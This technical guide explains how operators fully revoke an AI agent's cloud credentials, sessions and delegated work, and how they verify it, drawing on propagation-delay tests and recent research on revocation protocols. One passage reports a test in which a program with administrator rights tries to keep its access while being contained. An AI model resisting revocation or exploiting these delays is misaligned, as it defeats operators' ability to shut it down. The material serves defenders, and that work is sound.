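The table compares the main operations. "New tokens" are those that the agent would request after the operation.

| Operation | What it stops | What survives | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: disable a service account | Existing and new tokens | Standard API keys; unexpired tokens work again if someone re-enables the account | Yes |
| Google: disable a service account key | Authentication with that key | Tokens already issued and the account's other keys | Yes |
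| Google: delete a service account key | Authentication with that key | The same tokens and keys | No |
| Google: delete a service account | Existing and new tokens | Standard API keys | Usually, within 30 days |
| Google: delete a standard API key | Requests with that key, after a delay | The agent's service account and other keys | Yes, within 30 days |
| Entra: disable an agent identity | New tokens for that agent | Most tokens already issued, other agents from the blueprint, and the blueprint's credentials | Yes |
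| Entra: disable a blueprint | New tokens for all its agents | Most tokens already issued, and any managed identity the blueprint uses | Yes |
| Entra: delete a blueprint | New tokens for all its agents | Most tokens already issued, and the agents' directory entries until cleanup | Yes, within 30 days, but after cleanup each agent needs separate restoration |
| Azure: regenerate a storage account key | Requests and links signed with the old key | The account's second key and links signed with it | No |
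| Okta: disable all three records | New tokens | Tokens already issued, until they expire or someone revokes them | Yes |
| GitHub: revoke one type of credential | All of the chosen users' credentials of that type | Their credentials of other types | No, users must create new ones |
| GitHub: deauthorize one type of credential | Access to the company's resources with those credentials | The credentials themselves, for use elsewhere | Yes, users can authorize them again |

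## How long a revoked credential keeps working

Some of a provider's servers may still accept a key after an administrator deletes it, even if the console removes it from the list immediately. The time until every server enforces the deletion, called the propagation delay, can be a few seconds or, for one type of Google key, more than twenty minutes. To work out when an agent's access ends, an operator has to account for both this delay and the expiry times of all the agent's credentials.

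### Why a deletion takes time

A deleted key can keep working because large cloud providers don't check every request against a single central database. AWS, for example, keeps the master record of identities and policies for all its commercial Regions in Northern Virginia, and a deletion goes there first. Each Region, a group of data centers in one part of the world, checks requests against its own read-only copy, so a key deleted in Virginia still works in Frankfurt until the change reaches the copy there.

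AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* attributes the delay partly to the time it takes to send data between servers and Regions. Caching can add to the delay, as it does when a runtime caches a kill flag. Engineers call such a system eventually consistent, meaning that all copies of the data will agree at some point, but until then one server may accept a key that another rejects.

This design keeps customers' programs running when a network fails. According to AWS, programs in a Region that loses contact with the others can authenticate with long-term access keys indefinitely and request new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours. But if an operator deletes a key during the outage, the deletion can't reach the isolated Region, which would presumably accept the key until the connection returns. Such faults are rare, but they are a reason to have a kill flag that does not depend on the cloud's identity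 system.

### Aikido's test of deleted Google API keys

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (May 2026), Leon describes Aikido's test of how long standard Google API keys work after deletion. The team ran ten trials over two days. In each trial, they created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. They measured the time from the deletion to the last successful request. They also tested two other types of Google credential.

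| Deleted credential | Time until the last successful request |
|---|---|
| Standard API key, shortest of ten trials | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Standard API key, median | About 16 minutes |
| Standard API key, longest | Nearly 23 minutes |
| Newer type of Gemini API key | About 1 minute |
| Service account key | About 5 seconds |

All the trials used keys with access to Gemini, but the team separately saw the same behavior with keys for Google Maps and for BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Leon concludes that the delay depends on the type of credential, not on the service it gives access to.

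After the keys were deleted, the share of requests that succeeded fell unevenly. One minute after deletion, it was 79% in one trial and only 5% in another. Even 5% is useful to a thief, who would succeed twelve times a minute by sending four requests a second. An agent's runtime could also get through by accident, since many programs automatically retry failed requests.

The same unevenness can mislead an operator who tests a deleted key by sending one request. If 5% of requests still succeeded, that request would fail 19 times out of 20, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the key no longer worked.

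The success rate also varied by location. The team ran five more trials from machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia at the same time. In the first trial, the success rates during the first minute were 82%, 60% and 32% respectively. Over the whole period, the median was 22% for the Asian machine and about 49% for the other two. Leon could not explain the difference from outside Google, because Google does not necessarily send a request to the nearest server. An operator testing a revoked credential from Singapore might therefore see most requests refused while a thief in Virginia could still use it.

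Ten trials can't establish the maximum delay. If they were a random sample, an eleventh trial would have a one in eleven chance of showing a longer delay than all of them. The team also kept its request rate low to avoid burdening Google, and Leon does not know whether a higher rate would have revealed a longer delay. Aikido sells security software and gains from the publicity, but the experiment is simple enough for any Google Cloud customer to repeat. The team did a spot check a few weeks later to try to rule out a temporary network problem.

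Leon recommends treating the deletion of a standard key as taking 30 minutes and watching the key's traffic in Google's console during that time. Successful requests still appear under the deleted key, but Google groups refused requests from all of a project's deleted keys under one label, `apikey:UNKNOWN`. An operator therefore can't tell whether a refused request came from a thief using the newly deleted key or from a forgotten program using an older one.

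The delay also weakens the common precaution of creating a key for a single task and deleting it afterwards. If an agent needs a standard Google key for two minutes, the company has to assume the key will work for about 25 minutes.

### Google's response

Google told users in its deletion dialog that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests". Google Cloud's *Creating and managing API keys* also describes a deleted key as unusable and mentions no delay. However, Google Cloud does warn that when a user restores a deleted key, the change may take a few minutes to propagate.

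Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". As Leon understood it, Google considered the delay a known property of the system and not a security issue. As of December 2026, there was no public sign of a fix.

Google's answer only partly explains the 23-minute delay. A system that keeps copies around the world will always need some time to update them, but Google's service account keys also have to work worldwide, and they stopped working in about five seconds.

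Google is replacing standard keys for Gemini, for a different reason. In February 2026, Truffle Security showed that public keys meant for services such as Maps could silently gain access to Gemini. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* describes the replacements, called auth keys, which are tied to a service account. Google planned for Gemini to reject all standard keys by September 2026.

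According to a reply in *Account restricted to AQ. tokens after key exposure on GitHub*, a thread on Google's developer forum, AI Studio, Google's website for Gemini developers, now generates only auth keys. These begin with "AQ.", as did the newer Gemini keys that stopped working within about a minute in Aikido's test. If Google kept to its schedule, an agent that calls Gemini no longer depends on the type of key that is slow to stop working, though an agent that calls Maps may still have one.

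### Delays in AWS and in Google's permission system

Eduard Agavriloae of the security company OFFENSAI found that deleted AWS access keys keep working for about four seconds, according to Leon. But AWS warns that policy updates might take a few minutes to take effect.

The two figures are compatible, since Agavriloae's is for deleted keys and the warning is about policies, and a provider's warning has to cover unusually slow cases as well as typical ones. According to AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*, a change to its Key Management Service, which handles encryption keys, typically spreads in less than a few seconds but in some cases takes several minutes. KMS is separate from IAM, but the pattern is probably similar. An operator revoking an agent in AWS can expect the change to apply within seconds, but should allow several minutes in case it is slow.

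In Google Cloud, the delay depends on how the administrator removes the permission. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives these estimates:

| Change | Typical delay | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an allow or deny policy | 2 minutes | 7 minutes or longer |
| Change who belongs to a group | Several minutes | Hours or longer |
| Change who belongs to a group inside another group | Several minutes | Hours or longer |

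Google says that removing a member from a group generally takes longer to propagate than adding one, and that changes to nested groups are generally even slower. If the invoice agent gets its permissions because its service account belongs to a group called "finance-tools", removing the account from the group may leave the agent with access for hours. A deny policy that names the account should work sooner. A company that prefers to manage access through groups could set up a group that a deny policy already blocks, then add the agent's account to it in an emergency.

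### Agents that can edit their own permissions

A four-second delay is a small risk if the agent can only read and pay invoices. The risk is more serious if the agent can change permissions, including its own. While some servers still apply the old permissions, the agent may be able to undo the revocation before a person can respond.

Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* describes an AWS test of this problem. The tester gave a program full administrator rights and tried to contain it while it attempted to keep its access. The standard containment steps recommended by AWS all failed. Scripts that rapidly repeated some steps sometimes succeeded, but the tester did not consider them reliable against other programs.

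A deny placed in a service control policy worked, because an administrator inside one of the organization's ordinary accounts can't remove it. An operator should therefore place the deny for a powerful agent at a level the agent has no permission to change. The deny still takes time to spread, but the agent can't use that time to delete it.

Sonrai Security sells a product that relies on service control policies, so it has a commercial interest in this result. But the result also follows from how AWS assigns authority, and Sonrai credits OFFENSAI with documenting the same remedy. Sonrai notes that service control policies exist only in AWS organizations, so a company with one standalone account can't use them, and that they don't apply to identities in the organization's management account.

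AWS has since restricted what a deactivated key can do during the delay, which blocks one way of exploiting it but doesn't solve the general problem. A company can avoid most of the problem by not giving agents the right to change permissions, which the invoice agent doesn't need.

### Calculating when access ends

Access through a single credential ends at whichever of these times comes first:

- the credential's expiry
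- the time of the revocation plus the propagation delay

The second time exists only if the operator has made a change that denies this particular credential. If nobody denies an access key, access through it never ends. The agent's access as a whole ends with the last of its credentials. In symbols, if credential *i* expires at *eᵢ*, the operator denies it at *rᵢ*, and the denial takes *dᵢ* to reach every server, then

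*end of the agent's access = maximum over all i of minimum(eᵢ, rᵢ + dᵢ)*

Suppose the invoice agent's operator sets the kill flag at 10:00, deletes the access key at 10:05 and does nothing about the 12-hour session that began at 09:00. The key stops working within seconds or, at worst, minutes. But the session can still give the agent access until 21:00, 10 hours and 55 minutes after the deletion.

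Suppose the operator also attaches a deny-all policy to the agent's user at 10:05. If we take AWS's inexact "few minutes" as five, every server refuses both the key and the session by 10:10, and the agent loses access 10 hours and 50 minutes earlier than it would have without the policy.

The kill flag has already stopped the agent's runtime, so the remaining danger comes from anyone else who has a copy of the session. At one payment every ten seconds, they could make about 30 payments in five minutes. Without the policy, they could make 3,930 before 21:00.

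Unlike a deny-all policy, a policy that denies only older sessions can miss a new one, because the deleted key may still be able to obtain sessions until the deletion has reached every server. If the cut-off is exactly 10:05:00, the policy misses a session that AWS issues three seconds later, and at the default length that session would last until 22:05. An operator who writes such a policy by hand should set the cut-off a few minutes ahead, for example at 10:10.

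Most agents also have credentials outside AWS. Suppose the invoice agent has a standard Google API key and a one-hour token, obtained at 09:50, for an outside accounting service. At 10:05 the operator acts to cut off all of the agent's access, and also disables the secret it would need to get another accounting token. The table uses a delay of five minutes for AWS and, on Aikido's advice, 30 minutes for the Google key.

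| Credential | Expires | Operator's action at 10:05 | Access ends by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | Never | Deletes it | 10:10 |
| AWS session | 21:00 | Denies it with a deny-all policy | 10:10 |
| Standard Google API key | Never | Deletes it | 10:35 |
| Accounting token | 10:50 | Revokes it with the issuer, but the accounting service checks tokens locally | 10:50 |

The agent's access ends at 10:50, forty minutes after AWS has finished. Faster propagation in AWS or Google would not change that time. To end access sooner, the company would need an accounting service that checks with the issuer, or shorter-lived tokens.

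People often cause more of the delay than servers do. Suppose an operator deletes the key at 10:05, learns that a session is still active only from a suspicious download at 14:00, and attaches the deny policy at 14:10. Access ends at about 14:15. Propagation accounts for five minutes of that delay, but the operator was unaware of the active session for nearly four hours.

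## Delegated work that outlives the credential

By 10:10, the deleted key and the deny-all policy have ended the invoice agent's access to AWS. At 10:20, the company still pays another supplier, because the agent queued that payment at 09:50 and the program that carries out queued payments has its own credentials, which nobody has revoked.

AWS had no request from the agent to refuse at 10:20 because the agent had made its request half an hour earlier, when it still had permission to add payments to the queue. The payment program accepts whatever is in the queue. Companies build systems this way so that work still gets done after a crash or on a slow network, but this also means it gets done after the agent's access is revoked.

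### Where the work waits

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses "carrier" for anything that can preserve an agent's authority or pass it on. A credential is one kind of carrier, and the table shows some others that the invoice agent might leave behind.

| Carrier | How it can act after the revocation | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | The payment program reads it and pays | The program refuses messages that depend on the revoked authority and accounts for those it has already accepted |
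| Scheduled job | A scheduler starts the weekly payment run | Someone disables the schedule and accounts for runs already under way |
| Callback | A warehouse system reports a delivery to a web address that the agent registered, and this triggers a payment | Someone disables the callback and accounts for reports already received |
| Reservation | The bank has set money aside and pays it out on a later confirmation | The bank refuses the confirmation |
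| Sub-agent's task | The sub-agent keeps working with its own credential | Someone stops the task and any tasks that the sub-agent passed on |

Emptying the queue may not be enough, because other agents may already have read the agent's output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studied this with faulty data instead of revoked authority. In its smart-home test, a planning agent gave an assistant a corrupted schedule. When the system blocked the schedule only after the assistant had read it, an average of 13 lamp commands per run based on that schedule still went through. In the paper's workflow benchmarks, only 1 of 76 preventable actions had been issued when the alarm came. The other 75 would have come from work that had not yet run, so there was nothing in a queue to delete.

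### Cancellation is a request

An operator who knows about a delegated task can try to cancel it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has an extension called *Tasks* for requests that take too long to answer at once. The server returns a task ID, and the agent's software can use it to check for the result later or to send a cancel request. The server has to acknowledge the cancel request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement, and may end as "completed" if it finishes before the cancellation takes effect.

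The extension also lets the requesting software delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. This is convenient in ordinary use, but in an incident those records may include the only copy of the ID needed to check whether the payment went through.

A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, likewise specifies only an attempt to cancel a task, according to Zhu and Wang. They consider this reasonable because no protocol can guarantee that work can be recalled once it has passed an irreversible point on someone else's system.

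Cancellation can fail even inside one program. In Khan's tests of agent frameworks, some tools took effect after the framework had reported to the caller that the run was cancelled or had timed out. These tools ran in separate threads and kept running after the framework stopped waiting for them. One framework avoided the timeout problem by not allowing timeouts on tools it could not cancel.

### Three true observations and a late payment

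Zhu and Wang's main counterexample uses a queue and a reservation. In a version with the invoice agent, the agent reserves money at the bank at 09:50 and queues a message telling a shared payment worker to confirm the reservation. At 10:05 the operator cancels the agent's task, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's token, and sees that its process has exited. At 10:20 the worker reads the message and confirms the reservation, and the bank pays.

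Nothing the operator observed was false.

| Observation | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledged the cancellation | The service accepted or attempted a change to the task's state | Whether the underlying work, or anything it passed on, can still take effect |
| The issuer revoked the token | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Credentials derived from it, cached permissions, and work that services have already accepted |
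| The process exited | That one process ended | Remote tasks, queues, schedules and reservations that it set up |

Revoking the agent's token may not stop the payment. The agent needed the token to make the reservation, but the bank may not require it again at confirmation. Stopping the shared worker would prevent the payment, but it would also block the worker's legitimate payments for the treasurer.

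### Retiring a grant and placing barriers

Zhu and Wang therefore try to end one grant of authority everywhere without stopping the programs that used it. They call the first grant in a chain of delegation its root. For the invoice agent, the root is the finance director's permission to pay invoices. Their goal is "root-scoped authorization quiescence", a state in which no covered service will accept another action under the retired grant and someone has accounted for every relevant action accepted earlier.

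Each grant has a version number, called an epoch. Suppose the director's grant is at epoch 4. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. A central ledger retires epoch 4 and moves to epoch 5. In the same step it freezes a list of every service and connection through which the grant could act, and a list of the messages already sent under it. Nobody can now issue or extend authority under epoch 4. This step is called the cut.
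2. The protocol finds all work that depends on epoch 4, using records of the grant under which each piece of work was authorized.
3. Each service verifies the cut and places a barrier at the point where it accepts actions. It refuses any action under epoch 4 that arrives after the barrier, and issues a receipt for each relevant one that it accepted before.
4. The services account for every message on the frozen list. The recipient must have accepted it into work that the protocol covers, refused it at a barrier, or let it expire under an enforced deadline.
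5. Each service signs a statement of what it found, and a verifier combines the statements into a verdict.

The bank can still accept a payment after the cut, until it places its barrier. If the cut happens at 10:05:00 and the barrier follows at 10:05:08, a payment that the bank accepts at 10:05:03 goes ahead with a receipt. The bank refuses the confirmation at 10:20 because it comes after the barrier. Each service only has to order events in its own log, so the bank's clock and the company's don't have to agree.

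This works only if the 10:20 request carries a record that it depends on the director's grant. If the payment worker presents only its own credentials, the bank has no reason to refuse. A company would therefore have to add this record to every queue and program that handles delegated work, which is probably the most laborious part of the design.

The fourth step deals with messages in transit. One service can truthfully report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another can truthfully report an empty inbox just before it receives it. Putting the two reports together would suggest that no work remained. Computer scientists met the same problem decades ago when trying to detect whether a distributed computation had finished. Zhu and Wang's solution gives every message a unique identity and requires

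*messages sent = messages frozen at the cut = messages accounted for*

The comparison uses identities because two errors could cancel out in a simple count.

### Quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate

The verifier returns "quiescent" only if every listed service has a barrier and all work and messages are accounted for. It returns "not quiescent" if it finds evidence of something still live, such as an open task, even when other evidence is missing. If it finds nothing live but some of the evidence is missing, it returns "indeterminate".

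A two-way answer would force the verifier to count a silent service as either stopped or still active. Zhu and Wang argue that no verifier could always choose correctly. If a bank offers no barrier and no way to ask about pending payments, a bank with a payment waiting looks the same from outside as a bank without one. Waiting longer does not help unless the authority has an enforced expiry, so the protocol never treats a timeout as "quiescent". As a result, a single service that stays unreachable can prevent a positive verdict forever.

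"Quiescent" also does not mean that all work has finished. The payment accepted at 10:05:03 can still settle, and recovering the money is a separate task. Other work may continue under other grants.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 cases, and all 17 produced the outcomes they had registered. In the most informative cases, a worker was already running and an action was scheduled before anyone intervened. In the two cases with only a cancellation, the worker acknowledged it, but the action still went through afterwards. The action also went through after a cut without a barrier. As the theory predicts, adding a barrier to the cut stopped the action. The receiving program refused it in both cases that had a cut and a barrier, and it still refused after a restart and when a process tried to act on old data.

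A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered, for example by moving a message to after the cut. They had recalculated the records' digital fingerprints after each change, so the checker could detect the changes only from inconsistencies in the recorded events.

This is good evidence that the software follows the protocol's rules, but weak evidence about real clouds. The researchers wrote the protocol, the cases and the checker themselves. The tests used no outside provider, real credential or payment, and each "effect" was a harmless record in a local program. They compared the protocol with token revocation and process exit by reasoning from what those operations mean, without measuring either.

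The guarantee holds only if every route to an effect passes a checked point, which is also the condition for a kill flag to amount to revocation. It covers only registered services that supply sound evidence. If the company forgets to register a payment schedule, and no registered service checks the payments it triggers, the verifier can return "quiescent" while the schedule can still trigger a payment on Friday.

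### Sub-agents with a second authorization

To stop leftover work, an operator could revoke everything the agent ever delegated to, but that can stop sub-agents that someone else has also authorized. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a rule for withdrawing a single delegation, under which an agent loses its authority only if every delegation path from a root to that agent used the withdrawn link.

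Suppose the director has authorized both the invoice agent and an expenses agent, and both delegate to a payment sub-agent, which delegates to a receipts agent:

```
director -> invoice agent  -> payment sub-agent
director -> expenses agent -> payment sub-agent
payment sub-agent -> receipts agent
```

If the operator withdraws the link from the invoice agent to the payment sub-agent, the sub-agent and the receipts agent both keep their authority because each still has a path through the expenses agent. A cascade that revokes everything below the withdrawn link would stop both and delay employees' expense payments. If the operator instead withdraws the director's link to the invoice agent, only the invoice agent loses authority.

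In symbols, if *G* is the graph of delegations, *e* is the withdrawn link and reach(*G*) is the set of agents that some root can reach, then

*agents that lose authority = reach(G) minus reach(G without e)*

A program can compute this by tracing the graph once with the link and once without it.

An operator responding to an incident is likely to withdraw several links at once, and the system has to remove them all before it traces the graph. Suppose the operator withdraws both links into the payment sub-agent. Neither withdrawal alone removes anyone's authority, so a system that checks each one separately and combines the results revokes nobody, even though the two together cut off both the payment sub-agent and the receipts agent. In tests on random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of batches.

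A cascade can also revoke too little. If the receipts agent runs at another company and depends entirely on the withdrawn link, a cascade limited to the first company's records will miss it. VERA has each organization sign its delegations, so a service elsewhere can check who has lost authority without consulting a central register.

In recorded runs of LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, VERA preserved the shared agent in all 320 withdrawals where another authorization remained, while a full cascade revoked it every time. These results follow directly from the two rules, so they mainly show that the software works. The evidence that agents are often shared is more useful. Of 47 workflow graphs taken from 28 outside LangGraph applications, 31 contained at least one step with more than one incoming link, though not every such link delegates authority.

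VERA's rule applies only when any one authorization is enough. If company policy requires both the director and the treasurer to approve a payment, losing either approval should stop it, which requires a different calculation. The rule is also unsuitable when the sub-agent itself may be compromised. In that case the operator should revoke the whole identity, because a second valid authorization does not make a hijacked sub-agent safe.

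A trustworthy sub-agent may still hold work from the invoice agent. VERA determines who keeps authority, but not whether the expenses agent's trust in the payment sub-agent lets it pay the invoices in its queue. Zhu and Wang allow this only if a new authorization decision shows that the expenses agent's grant covers exactly the same remaining operation. A grant to reimburse employees would not cover a supplier's invoice, so the sub-agent could keep paying expenses but would have to drop the queued invoices.

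### A revocation received but not enforced

Barriers and withdrawn links work only where the enforcement points apply them. Many companies send agents' tool calls through several gateways, each of which keeps its own copy of who may do what. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation's progress through such a system into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
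|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sending service has queued a notice of it |
| C2 | The receiving service has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiving service has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has applied it |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period |

Any of the first four stages can be mistaken for a successful revocation. To show this, the researchers built a system of 16 AWS machines with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation but could not pass it on to its gateways, which allowed 112 of 225 tool calls. All 112 created a file or a database entry. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds, and again on a second set of machines.

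The 112 calls are the ones the researchers had assigned to the blocked gateways, so the number doesn't measure how often such faults occur. The experiment does show that the blocked connection caused the failure. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways applied the revocation and denied all 225 calls.

This differs from a propagation delay, because waiting five or even thirty minutes would not have helped. The sender had no reason to retry because it had already received an acknowledgement. A related test used a second delivery method, in which the receiver fetches pending notices. This method worked when used alone, but it did not recover a notice that the sender had already marked as delivered.

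Liu and colleagues also ran a live agent on ten file and database tasks and revoked its authority after its first tool call. In 20 runs, the revocation reached the gateways, which denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. In another 20 runs, the revocation got only as far as the receiver, and the agent made 344 more calls. All of them went through, and 145 changed something. The agent chose each step based on the last result, and it often gave up after a denial, so the difference between 344 and 31 reflects the agent's reactions as well as the fault itself.

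The researchers' monitor reports a revocation as complete only after it has receipts from every listed gateway and has checked the files and databases directly throughout the whole period. Otherwise, it can report partial enforcement, missing evidence or a violation. A late receipt does not erase a violation. In eight of the researchers' own test cases, the full monitor made no errors, while a rule that accepted gateway receipts alone wrongly reported completion five times.

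A "complete" verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period that someone registered in advance. If the company registered the gateways the invoice agent used but not the payment program, the monitor could report completion at 10:15 and the program could still pay the supplier at 10:20.

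## Carrying out and checking a true revocation

To end the invoice agent's access, an operator has to act in several systems. The order matters because the agent, or a thief with its keys, can use whatever access remains to replace what the operator has just removed.

### The procedure and the reasons for its order

The sequence below suits an agent that is misbehaving for reasons nobody yet knows.

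1. Set the kill flag. It is the quickest step to take and to undo, and the agent stops paying while the operator prepares the others.
2. Save logs and state, including the runtime's memory and the identity's current permissions. Later steps can destroy this evidence. A runtime whose calls suddenly fail may crash and restart with an empty memory, and if it uploads its logs under its own identity, a deny policy stops the upload. Slow copying can continue during the next steps.
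3. Apply a deny policy from a level the agent cannot edit, such as a service control policy in AWS. This comes before work on individual credentials because it also blocks the identity's keys and sessions that the operator doesn't know about.
4. Stop the issue of new credentials. The operator removes the agent's right to assume roles, disables its record at each token issuer, and ends any arrangement in which one cloud trusts another's tokens.
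5. Disable the keys. The deny policy already blocks them, but they would work again as soon as someone lifted it.
6. End sessions and revoke refresh tokens. A program with a working key can replace a lost session within seconds, so this has to follow the two steps before it.
7. Revoke keys at outside services. Each service needs separate work, while a deny policy closes most of a cloud at once.
8. Cancel delegated work. The agent can no longer add to its queue, so a list of what is waiting will stay complete.
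9. Look for identities and keys that the agent created. A search made earlier could miss one created a minute later. The operator takes each discovery through the same steps, starting with the deny policy, and searches again until nothing new turns up.
10. Test every old credential.
11. Delete what the company no longer needs. Deletion comes last because it can make a mistake impossible to reverse.

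Trust between clouds is easy to overlook. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* gives the example of an agent with a Microsoft Entra identity that can also work in Google Cloud because a setting there accepts Entra's tokens. Will Pocknell of Insight, a technology company, advises removing that setting when retiring the agent.

Keys from outside providers are slow to revoke because the company may not control the accounts behind them. Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, a summary of an article sponsored by the identity security company BeyondTrust, makes this point about the OpenCode breach. Only the issuer can revoke a key that an agent stores, and the account holder who has to request it may not know about the leak. Some OpenCode users reported unauthorized charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

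A second person, if there is one, should therefore start on the outside services immediately. That person can also pause the payment program, since the payment queued at 09:50 will otherwise go out at 10:20. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's unfinished work by whether anyone can undo it, which makes stopping a payment more urgent than dealing with a half-written draft.

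The order changes if an outsider is already using the key. The kill flag doesn't stop them, so the deny policy should come first, even if some evidence is lost. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. An operator who spends ten minutes copying memory before applying the policy could act too late.

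The choice is harder when the agent shares an identity with the nightly report, because the deny policy stops both. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, recommends preparing a decision tree around two questions: what the company can isolate without breaking production, and what it would lose by doing nothing. Missing a report is clearly better than leaving an agent able to pay strangers, but if the agent can only read public price lists, the operator can reasonably wait until the report has finished.

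### Why a single refusal proves little

To test a revocation, the operator uses each old credential to send a request that reads something unimportant and changes nothing. The service must refuse every request, but one refusal per credential is weak evidence because other servers may not have applied the change yet.

If a share *p* of requests still succeeds, and each request is equally likely to reach any server, the chance that *n* requests all fail is

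*(1 − p)ⁿ*

In one of Aikido's trials, 5% of requests succeeded. At that rate, there is a 36% chance that twenty requests in a row all fail, and the operator needs to send about 60 to bring that chance below 5%. If only 1% of requests succeed, the operator needs about 300.

Those numbers are too optimistic if all the requests come from one machine, because the requests may keep reaching the same few servers. The operator should send them from several regions, especially any where a thief might be. The requests should also span the whole propagation delay, since sixty requests sent within fifteen seconds cover only those fifteen seconds. For the standard Google key, a reasonable test sends one request every ten seconds for 30 minutes from each of three regions, or 540 in all. If any succeed near the end, the test continues until none has succeeded for several minutes.

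A service may also refuse a request for reasons unrelated to the revocation, such as a wrong clock on the sender's machine, a network rule that blocks the test machine, or an outage. If the same request succeeds from the same machine with a working credential, that rules out most of these causes. The table shows how tests of the invoice agent's credentials could still mislead.

| Old credential | Harmless request | How the result could mislead |
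|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | Ask AWS which identity the key belongs to | AWS answers even if a policy denies the identity everything, so an answer means only that the key is still active |
| AWS session from 09:00 | List the names of the stored invoices | A refusal proves nothing if the agent never had permission to list them |
| Standard Google API key | Look up one address in Google Maps | Google may refuse because someone restricted the key to other services |
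| Accounting token | Read the company's name from its account | After 10:50 the service refuses the token because it has expired, even if the revocation failed |
| Secret for obtaining accounting tokens | Request a new token | A successful request creates another token that the operator has to revoke |

Testing the revocation requires a request that needs permission. A deny policy doesn't block authentication, so AWS will keep returning the session's identity to whoever holds its credentials until 21:00.

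To test a revocation, the operator needs copies of the old credentials, which are dangerous if the revocation has failed. The operator should keep the copies only on the test machines, destroy them afterwards, and record the machines' addresses so that nobody mistakes the tests for an attack.

### Searching the logs for later use

Operators can test only the credentials they know about. A thief may have obtained a session that nobody at the company has seen, and the access logs are the best place to find it.

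A Help Net Security article proposes recording when each retired agent's identity was disabled and when anything last acted under that identity. If the second time is later, the agent's access is still in use. The author works for Sprinto, which sells compliance software, but the comparison doesn't require buying a special product.

The search results need some interpretation. The operator denied the invoice agent's identity at 10:05 and expected the change to apply everywhere by 10:10. A request that succeeded at 10:07 probably did so because the change was still propagating, but one that succeeded at 14:00 means the revocation failed. A refused request at 14:00 shows that the policy works, but also that someone or something still has a credential and is trying to use it. The 10:20 payment won't appear under the agent's identity because the payment program made it, so the search has to include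 programs that carry out the agent's work.

An empty search result can also be misleading. AWS does not log downloads of stored files unless the customer turns that logging on, so someone could download the invoices at 14:00 without leaving an entry in the usual log. Companies have to turn it on before an incident.

The operator should rely on logs that the agent could not change. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends using the records of the system that received the requests and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises organizations to collect logs on a separate platform protected against tampering, according to MeriTalk. CISA's advice is about attackers who use AI agents, but it also applies to a company's own agent.

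A single search on the day of the incident would miss any later use of the agent's credentials. In the LiteLLM case, the attacker used the master key 136 days after its exposure. An alarm on any further request under the agent's identity should stay in place for months, and the company has to keep its logs at least as long. TechRadar's article mentions that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not investigate such a case.

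### Comparing the inventory with what issuers issued

The company's list of credentials may be incomplete, so the operator should compare it with each issuer's records:

*credentials unaccounted for = issued − expired − revoked and tested*

Suppose the company's list shows one AWS session, started at 09:00, but AWS's log shows that the same key was used to start another at 09:40. The deny-all policy blocks both. The operator still has to find out who requested the second one, because it may have been a thief who has copied other keys too.

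The comparison has to include services that accept credentials from elsewhere. A revocation command can succeed while another system still accepts the token, so the operator closes the incident too early. Wes (2026) describes this problem in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, a blog post about new guidance on tokens from the US standards institute NIST.

Some credentials, such as links signed with an Azure storage account key, never appear in an issuer's records. The operator can't reconcile those one by one, so they have to replace the key that signed them.

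The result for each credential should be "refused", "still accepted" or "unknown", much like the three verdicts in Zhu and Wang's protocol. If an outside service doesn't answer, the result should be "unknown", because counting it as a success would hide a credential that may still work.

### Deleting the identity or keeping it disabled

After the tests, the company has to decide what to do with the disabled identity. Deleting it makes it much harder to reactivate. If the identity is only disabled, someone repairing a failed job months later could re-enable the invoice agent without knowing why a colleague had disabled it. An attacker with administrator rights could also re-enable it.

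Keeping the identity lets companies reverse a mistake. Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, a technology services provider, told IT Brew that companies should deactivate an agent without fully removing it, and archive its prompts and other settings so they can restore it quickly. In the same article, Pocknell describes offboarding as cleaning up an agent's artifacts until it is almost as if the agent had never existed.

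Pocknell's approach is risky if "artifacts" includes the evidence. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that spent 18 months helping decide who qualified for a loan. Two years after its retirement, a lawyer asks why it rejected a customer. To answer, the lender needs the model, prompt, data and policy in use on the day of the decision, and a copy of the agent's final settings may show none of them.

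A disabled account doesn't contain most of that information either. It preserves the identity's permissions and makes old log entries easier to interpret, but the company can export what it needs for both before deleting the account. The main reasons to keep the account are therefore that the company can restore it and can see who still tries to use it.

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
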